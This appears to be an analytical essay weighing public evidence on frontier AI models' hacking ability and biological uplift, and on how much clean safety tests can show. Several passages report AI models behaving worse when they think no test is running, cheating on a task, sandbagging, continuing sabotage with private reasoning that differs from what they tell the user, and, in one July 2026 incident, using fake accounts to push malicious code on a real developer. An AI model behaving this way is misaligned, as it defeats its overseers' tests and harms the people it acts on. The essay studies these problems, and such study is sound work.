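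AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That increase alone isn't strong evidence of improvement. With nine successes in 20 attempts overall, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time by chance.

Another simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. It involves computers that run industrial equipment, and the first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model had failed, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that studies AI progress.

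AISI's results are the best independent confirmation of Claude Mythos Preview's ability, because AISI designed the exercises and ran the model itself. They answer the first of the four questions for weakly defended networks.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a small program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gave the sceptics their best evidence when he published the results of a Mythos scan on May 11.

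Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the model examined about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After a few hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The model also listed about 20 bugs that it did not count as vulnerabilities, and nearly all seemed to be real.

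Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was meaningfully better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

He never used Mythos himself. He had signed a contract for access through the Linux Foundation, but weeks later he still had no access, so he accepted someone else's offer to run the scan and send him the report. *on curl and mythos* (2026), a blogger's reply, raises this lack of direct access as its first point.

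Stenberg thought that it made little difference, since he wouldn't have had time to try many different prompts anyway, but it probably made some. According to the scan's description of its method, the model confirmed each finding by rereading the source code. In Anthropic's searches, the model had also run the program to test its suspicions, which is a much better way to catch false alarms. Anthropic had also searched OpenBSD a thousand times, while Stenberg reported on a single initial scan.

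Another reply is that curl was an unfair target because other AI tools had already found the easy bugs. Stenberg made this point himself, and added that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

Mythos's scan of curl in May missed at least one vulnerability. In June, curl published 18 vulnerabilities with a single release, the most in its history, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a rival AI system for finding flaws. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest ever reported in curl, which must have been in the code when Mythos scanned it. Either the model was worse at finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement implied, or one quick scan was a poor way to use it.

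AISLE claimed another success in August. Stenberg had posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports, and that curl accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. Stanislav Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist, and his article ends by inviting readers to buy an audit. However, the result is stronger than most vendors' comparisons because Stenberg posted before AISLE's search and curl's team judged the findings.

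### Whether Stenberg changed his mind

Stenberg's later posts do not change his verdict on Mythos, but they describe a project struggling to cope with AI-found flaws. In his October post *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) objected to people who told him to disregard reports made with AI. He wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the new ones were typically accurate. The difficulty was their number, with hundreds arriving within a few months, all involving AI. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. It had published only 188 in its whole history up to May.

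Stenberg has consistently criticised the tools for exaggerating how much bugs matter. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe AI as "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context.

In November, Anthropic's own scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). curl's maintainers accepted five, all as low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and said that three weren't bugs. They found the remaining report completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

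The maintainers' severity ratings therefore matched Anthropic's in only four of the 45 cases, or 9%, compared with 89% agreement among Anthropic's contractors in April. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, and ratings near the bottom of the scale are probably harder to get right than critical ones. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so the model behind them was much better at finding problems than at rating their severity.

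Anthropic employee Luna Tong had already used the same service, on September 15, to report a more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the project moved its next release two weeks earlier to fix it. curl rated the flaw "high", a rating it had given only two others since 2021.

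Even then, Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely. The victim would have to upload roughly the right amount of data to the malicious server, the computer's memory would have to be arranged in a particular way, and the attacker would have only about 23 bytes to work with. An attempt would most likely cause a crash.

Stenberg said in May that modern AI models in general were good at finding flaws, and later evidence has supported him. His claim that Mythos was no great advance on the others has also held up, at least for curl. But his scan tested only how well Mythos found flaws, not whether it could exploit them.

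### Firefox and the other partners

Mozilla, by contrast, said that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's summary of Mozilla's account, the model was as good as elite security researchers but found no entirely new classes of flaw.

Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, so its praise alone would be weak evidence. The fixes are better evidence, because Mozilla's engineers had to decide that each flaw was worth repairing in a product they know well. Mythos also found 271 more flaws after its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already searched at least part of Firefox's code. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 of Opus 4.6's findings and that all of them were real.

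Firefox is a much larger program than curl and, as far as the public record shows, had been through fewer AI searches. That might account for most of the difference. The remaining problem is that nobody has published a comparison in which Opus 4.6 got as many attempts at Firefox as Mythos did.

Other partners' reports are useful because they come from people who know their own systems, but they have the same weakness, since the companies were reporting on a tool they wanted to keep using. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos and OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare noted that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped Cloudflare decide which minor flaws to fix first.

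### What the smaller models were shown

Soon after the announcement, AISLE said that small, cheap models could do much of what Mythos had done. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave a range of models the functions containing the best-known flaws Anthropic had reported, using a single prompt. All eight models he tried on the FreeBSD function found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked out the full chain of reasoning, but others missed it or declared the code secure.

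Fort gave the models a lot of help. He had already picked out the right function from the millions of lines of code in the operating system, and he told the models that it handled data arriving over the network and which value came from the incoming message. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show that these models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

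A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. Fort followed up by running six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the faulty code as in the corrected code. If one function in a thousand contained such a flaw, a report of one would raise the chance that the function was faulty from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

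In a better follow-up experiment, *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner in which a cheap model describes a file, looks for flaws, and then generates arguments over several rounds for and against each one being real. He gave six models the entire 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the corrected file, so a report of this flaw was 13 times as likely when it was there. The numbers are small, and only three of the models had taken part in the earlier test. Those three gave four false alarms in nine runs in the earlier test and one in nine with the scanner, but they found the real flaw less often with the scanner, in six of nine runs instead of all nine.

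He had still chosen the file, so he tested the scanner without that help by running it over the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of findings that passed its own checks, and his team examined the 30 or 40 that it rated most likely to be real. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. FreeBSD's security team also began investigating a memory flaw that appeared to be 26 years old. All of this work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

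This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws in important software if someone builds a sensible system around it. It is weaker evidence that the cheap model would have found Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw without a hint, because a human might never see a correct warning among hundreds of others. *System Over Model, Tested*, a rerun by an outside researcher, found this problem. Two open-weight models searched about 50 files, and both seemed to miss the flaw. When the researcher ran the search again, the flaw turned up, but among many false positives.

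Small models may also be unable to run a more elaborate search. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how the programmer who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998 tried several models in a bug-hunting system. A small version of Qwen couldn't run the system, so the programmer used another open-weight model, GLM 5.1, on its developer's computers.

None of these researchers got a small model to produce a complete working attack. Fort asked the models how they would fit the long FreeBSD attack into the available space, and several suggested plausible solutions, though not the one Mythos had used. He didn't run their suggestions, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

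### Whether the ability was new

Outside testing confirms that Mythos Preview can develop exploits. Carnegie Mellon researchers built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets the faulty version and the fix, and has to build an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained the ability to run its own code in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so in the standard set-up. The only other successful entry on the leaderboard used a proprietary system and succeeded in 2 of the 41 cases.

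Another group of academics tested models on 898 known flaws, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview used the intended flaw to break in 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, which would normally be a reason for caution. For ExploitBench, though, the academics designed the tasks and checked the results and transcripts, and a program scored the attacks. One of the academics, Seunghyun Lee, wrote that he had once discussed a method of attack with another expert and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos had carried it out flawlessly with no public description to copy.

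Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploits, into a single scale. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend among AI models since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Even three months would be a noticeable jump, though much less dramatic than the announcement made it sound.

Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Its count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending could also explain the increase. The $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches the size of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, and a similar surge of spending on an older model might also have led to many more discoveries. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main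 advantages were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious.

Stenberg and Anthropic can both be largely right, because the curl scan tested the skill in which Mythos was least clearly ahead of other models, and Anthropic's most impressive results came from the other skill.

### How long Anthropic had it to itself

Epoch AI found that hacking benchmarks understated Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models scored about the same on a range of these benchmarks, and sceptics took this to mean that Mythos had never been special. According to Epoch AI, the scores were close partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners got a much stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to show which model was better.

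On Epoch AI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and the stronger Mythos Preview was about seven. That puts OpenAI roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic. This estimate is quite uncertain, because the range for GPT-5.5 was one to five months and overlaps with the range for Mythos.

Anthropic had never said that its lead would last. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to become widely available in six to 12 months. Within three weeks, Anthropic put one on general sale, with safeguards meant to block hacking. It also released Mythos 5, which did modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. The forecast may still be about right for attackers, because a model that refuses to write attacks doesn't give them its hacking ability.

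The ability was therefore rare in April at the level of the stronger Mythos Preview, but other developers were not far behind, and the ability to spot flaws was never very rare. So a company that withholds a model can only delay the harm that other models will make possible anyway.

### Whether a general release would have added risk

Estimating added risk requires comparing what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model in April with what would have happened if it hadn't. Suppose a general release would have let attackers break into 40 more companies a month and let defenders prevent 15 more break-ins a month, for a net increase of 25. If a rival would have sold an equally able model seven months later, Anthropic's earlier release would have caused 175 extra break-ins. If the rival was only two months behind, it would have caused 50.

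Nobody has measured the 40 or the 15. The benchmarks can't supply either number, because they test what a model does to a program or network that nobody is actively defending, and they don't measure how many criminals would use the model.

The best argument that the added risk would have been large is based on flaws that are already public. When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong and then target any machine that lacks it. Carlini and colleagues say that much of the real damage from hacking comes from such flaws, and that the time it takes to write an exploit holds attackers back. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked usable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of those.

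This route to harm depends on writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos really was ahead. It doesn't require finding new flaws, so Fort's experiments with small models hardly affect the argument. Epoch AI didn't discuss this specific route, but it concluded that if abilities like these were widely available, flaws would probably have to be patched much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast is reasonable, but it is based on the same test results as everything else, not on separate observations of harm.

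Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 went on sale and no catastrophe followed. That makes the most alarming predictions less likely for models of about that strength. But GPT-5.5 was weaker than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic withheld, and a model can do harm without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic puts the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it admits the figure is hard to estimate. A model that raised that cost by 5% would add $25 billion a year, and researchers might take years to notice.

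curl provides a small example of how hard this is to judge. Its maintainers were so tired of vulnerability reports that they stopped accepting them for the whole of July, while AI tools were finding flaws in other projects as fast as ever. According to Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, no emergency arose and paying customers weren't worried. He also said that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage during the break, though it would surprise him.

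Later events haven't settled the question either. The models that Anthropic released in June had safeguards, and the government took them offline within days, so their record is weak evidence of what an unrestricted release in April would have done. Anthropic promised a July report on lessons learned and flaws fixed. A long list of fixed flaws would show that Glasswing had done useful work, but not how many of those flaws criminals would otherwise have found and used.

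An uplift study would come closer to measuring the danger. Researchers could ask two groups of skilled people to attack copies of the same well-defended network, one using Mythos without its safeguards and the other using the best tools already on sale. AISI has said its future simulations will include active monitoring and people responding to attacks as they happen, so one of those could serve as the network. Someone would still have to estimate how many real attackers would use such a model and how quickly their targets would install fixes, and Anthropic is no better placed to do that than anyone else.

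## What a test that finds no danger shows

Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could. If it had failed all ten times, AISI would have learned much less, because the model might still have succeeded on an eleventh attempt, with a bigger computing budget, or with better instructions.

A test that appears to find danger can also be wrong, but someone can usually check the result. In AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, automatic graders flagged a few cases of apparent sabotage, which AISI's staff read and attributed to grading errors. When a test finds no danger, reviewers have nothing comparable to read, because the open question is what the model would have done in a test that nobody ran.

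A clean result is some evidence that the danger is absent, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the test would catch the danger if it existed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%. If the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 41%. If a developer reports "no evidence of danger" without estimating this detection rate, readers can't tell how much the result should reassure them.

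### How a test can miss an ability

The most common worry is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get the model to do its best. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed AI models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which, using questions they chose from 20 versions. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. A tester who had used only those questions would have wrongly concluded that the second model couldn't tell a test from real use, because a different question would have shown that it could.

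Testers also run out of time. In September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. METR said it wasn't assessing the model's alignment, so the lack of any alignment problem in its summary is no evidence that the model was well aligned.

Some tests are too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that METR couldn't establish an upper bound on its ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but in reaching that view it also considered trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant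 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Testers may examine a different version of a model from the one customers get. METR published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot. Further training can change the results. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the first version had failed to complete.

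### What 300 clean trials leave open

Even a well-designed test has a limited number of trials. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model behaves dangerously at a rate p, the chance of seeing no dangerous behavior in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. At any higher rate, the test would probably have found at least one case. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It works well when n is above 30.

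After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, and it would misbehave about a million times in 100 million uses. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million, which would still allow about 100 incidents in the same number of uses.

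In its sabotage study, AISI had models act as research agents inside AI companies in 297 scenarios, and none sabotaged the work unprompted. If each scenario is one independent trial, the upper bound on the rate of unprompted sabotage is again about 1%. AISI said the result wasn't enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety research.

AISI also ran a harsher test, giving models the beginning of a sabotage attempt and checking whether they continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where the beginning included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the attempt, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5% to 8% for the older models. A model may never meet such a situation in real use, but this test revealed differences between the models that the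 first test had not.

The 1% is an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such a bound in later calculations to be cautious can make bad decisions. It recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. Suppose experience with similar models is equivalent to having seen one incident in 10,000 trials. Another 300 clean trials would move the estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 10,300. The expected number of incidents in 100 million uses would then be about 9,700, compared with a million at a 1% rate, and nearly all of that reduction would come from the earlier experience.

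All this assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Testers write some of the questions themselves, take others from older tests, and often make many versions of the same question. If 300 trials are 30 situations each reworded ten times, the bound could be closer to 10% than 1%.

Rare situations are a bigger problem. Suppose a model always misbehaves in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 real uses. A random sample of 300 uses would have a 3% chance of including that situation. A test set written by people who hadn't thought of it would miss it even with a million trials. In 100 million real uses, the model would misbehave this way 10,000 times.

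Malicious users don't behave like a random sample either. They keep trying after a refusal, and if one of them finds a request that works, others can copy it. A low average failure rate is therefore more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate misuse. Tests can also overestimate risk, since testers often provoke a model much more than ordinary customers do. A model that passes such a test may do even better in normal use.

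### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best-known clean result on biological danger comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

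The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks covered handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

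The main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would miss such an effect 64% of the time, and would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. Someone who gave the doubling a 50% chance should therefore lower that to about 40% on hearing that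 the trial found no significant difference. The actual counts justify going somewhat lower, because the AI group did slightly worse.

The secondary results look better for the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was statistically significant. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

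The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. I still think a modest benefit is more likely than none, because the results on intermediate steps also suggest one.

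The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how a skilled person holds a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

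### What "cannot rule out" means

The models available to the AI group included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that this model would help with biological weapons. That statement was about the state of the company's evidence, which the trial left almost unchanged, because Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate either. The trial therefore didn't prove Anthropic wrong.

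Their trial does make a stronger claim look unlikely, namely that the AI models of mid-2025 would let large numbers of untrained people do this kind of laboratory work. Even with AI, about 95% of the participants failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, although the trial provided the laboratory and materials.

The trial gives little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models. It left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models are well over a year old, and a repeat with current ones might find a much bigger effect, especially if participants had more practice using them.

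By September 2026 Anthropic had gone from saying that it couldn't rule out a danger to judging, with some uncertainty, that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This claim could be true even if the 2025 trial had found no benefit at all. Testing it would take a new trial of the current model, with people who have that background.

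Anthropic's safety claim now concerns a higher threshold, whether a model can replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold after giving the model to teams of specialists, among others. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in another. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

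Mowshowitz agreed with the company's conclusion but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His first complaint is more damaging, because readers can't judge how hard a test was to pass without knowing the pass mark. The participants' statements also depend on guesses about how they would have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had 76 people work without it.

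### Models that suspect a test

AI models may behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Test results may then be a poor guide to how the models usually behave. Researchers call this recognition of a test "evaluation awareness".

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. In AISI's sabotage study, all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

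Recent models also often consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested, which is different from being able to recognise a test when asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model was sure, and a model that always considers the possibility may be no better at recognising tests.

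Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that read a model's internal activity during its automated audits. The results suggested that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices got better or worse, or by how much.

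Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognize a test. Anthropic said Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed that awareness and decreased when they added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much the same anyway.

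How much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested may depend on the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did this in a couple of days, used one task chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and calls the results very tentative. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and a tester who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats on this task when nobody mentions a test.

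The same uncertainty affects a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test, tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to pressure him. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The newer models are safer if training caused the improvement, but they may only be better at spotting tests if awareness did.

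### What this does to claims of safety

Claims about what a model would do are weakened most when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the 300 clean trials, and that it always behaves well when it is suspicious. Only the other 12 trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 clean trials give an upper bound of 22% on the rate of bad behaviour, compared with 1% for all 300.

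That is the worst case. If suspicion makes no difference to the model's behaviour, all 300 trials count and the bound is still 1%. If the model is just as suspicious in real use, its good behaviour in tests should carry over as well. But a developer that reports the clean trials without measuring the effect of suspicion leaves readers with a range from 1% to 22%. To bring the worst-case figure down to 1%, the testers would need 7,500 trials of the same kind rather than 300.

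*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. I think that was the right decision, because a reassuring report would have been almost impossible to interpret, even though people could easily have quoted it.

Claims about what a model can do are also vulnerable, though less so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of ability. A sandbagging model would look less dangerous than it is, however much time and money the testers had.

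Researchers have two main ways to make a clean result more convincing. First, they can plant a fault and see whether a test finds it. In work described in the same paper on disposition drift, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, and it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A method that exposes a planted fault can detect at least some faults, though one that arose by accident might be harder to find. Second, researchers can study real use, where there is no test to recognise. This is one attraction of placing outside assessors inside a company, the subject of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

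### Why claims of danger suffer less

If a model breaks into a network during a test, evaluation awareness is no reason to doubt that it can do so, as long as testers have checked that it didn't cheat. It could have cheated, for example, by exploiting a feature that only a test would have.

A simulated setting gives more reason to doubt a claim about tendency, because a model might attack someone there after concluding that nobody is there to be hurt. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026).

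However, the reasons it gave for this were invalid, and it often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July the developer was real, so the model's belief that he wasn't would not have protected him.

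## Confirming claims whose evidence is kept secret

On December 2, 2026, three American security agencies announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They didn't say which encryption, which companies, or how serious the weaknesses were. They may have had good reason, because a full description would help anyone who wanted to read other people's messages. But a developer that had found only a minor weakness would also welcome a reason to withhold its evidence.

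When the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a developer can still prove a few limited facts about it. The developer can also show the evidence to a small number of experts and ask everyone else to trust them.

### Committing to a document without showing it

Publishing details of the unfixed flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found would have helped attackers, so in April Anthropic instead published hash commitments to its documents about them.

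A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. A computer can compute a file's code almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long file from its code or to write a second file with the same code.

To commit to a report without revealing it, a developer adds a long random number to the finished report, hashes the file, and publishes the hash somewhere that other people will copy it, which fixes the date. Without the random number, someone could guess the contents of a short report and confirm the guess by hashing it. After the maintainers repair the flaw, the developer publishes the report and the random number. If readers hash the file and get the same result, they know that the developer had that exact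 report by the earlier date.

A match between a document and its code would be good evidence that Anthropic already had the document when it made its claims in April, rather than finding the evidence afterwards. It wouldn't show that the flaws mattered, because the code would match just as well if the document described a trivial bug, or a false alarm like the ones Mythos produced for curl. Until a document is published, its code shows hardly anything, and it is unclear how many of the April documents Anthropic has published since.

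A developer could also commit to 100 reports and later publish only the good ones. Outsiders would at least know how many were missing, which they usually don't when a developer withholds test results. Letting an outsider choose which reports to open would be better still. If 20 of the 100 were worthless, a developer could always choose ten good ones to open, but ten chosen at random would all be good only about 10% of the time. The outsider could read the reports in confidence, so the flaws they describe would stay secret until someone fixed them.

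### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical discoveries can come with a much stronger guarantee than bug reports. Normally other experts check a proof by reading it, which can take months, and they sometimes miss mistakes. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A reader who trusts that program only has to check that the definitions and the final theorem mean what the author says they mean. The check is equally reliable whether the author is a professor, an AI model or a company with a financial interest in the result.

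Anthropic used Lean in the lattice cryptography work it published in November 2026, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Lean can establish that a theorem about an attack is true, but not that the attack would be useful.

Some attacks don't come with a complete proof. For example, the fastest known way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer depends on assumptions about its running time that seem to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. Even when there is a complete proof, it normally has to be published before outsiders can check it, and publishing the proof of a dangerous attack reveals the attack. Lean on its own can therefore give outsiders a reason to trust a proof, but it can't keep the attack secret.

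Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for that second problem. They let someone prove a statement without revealing anything except that it is true. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

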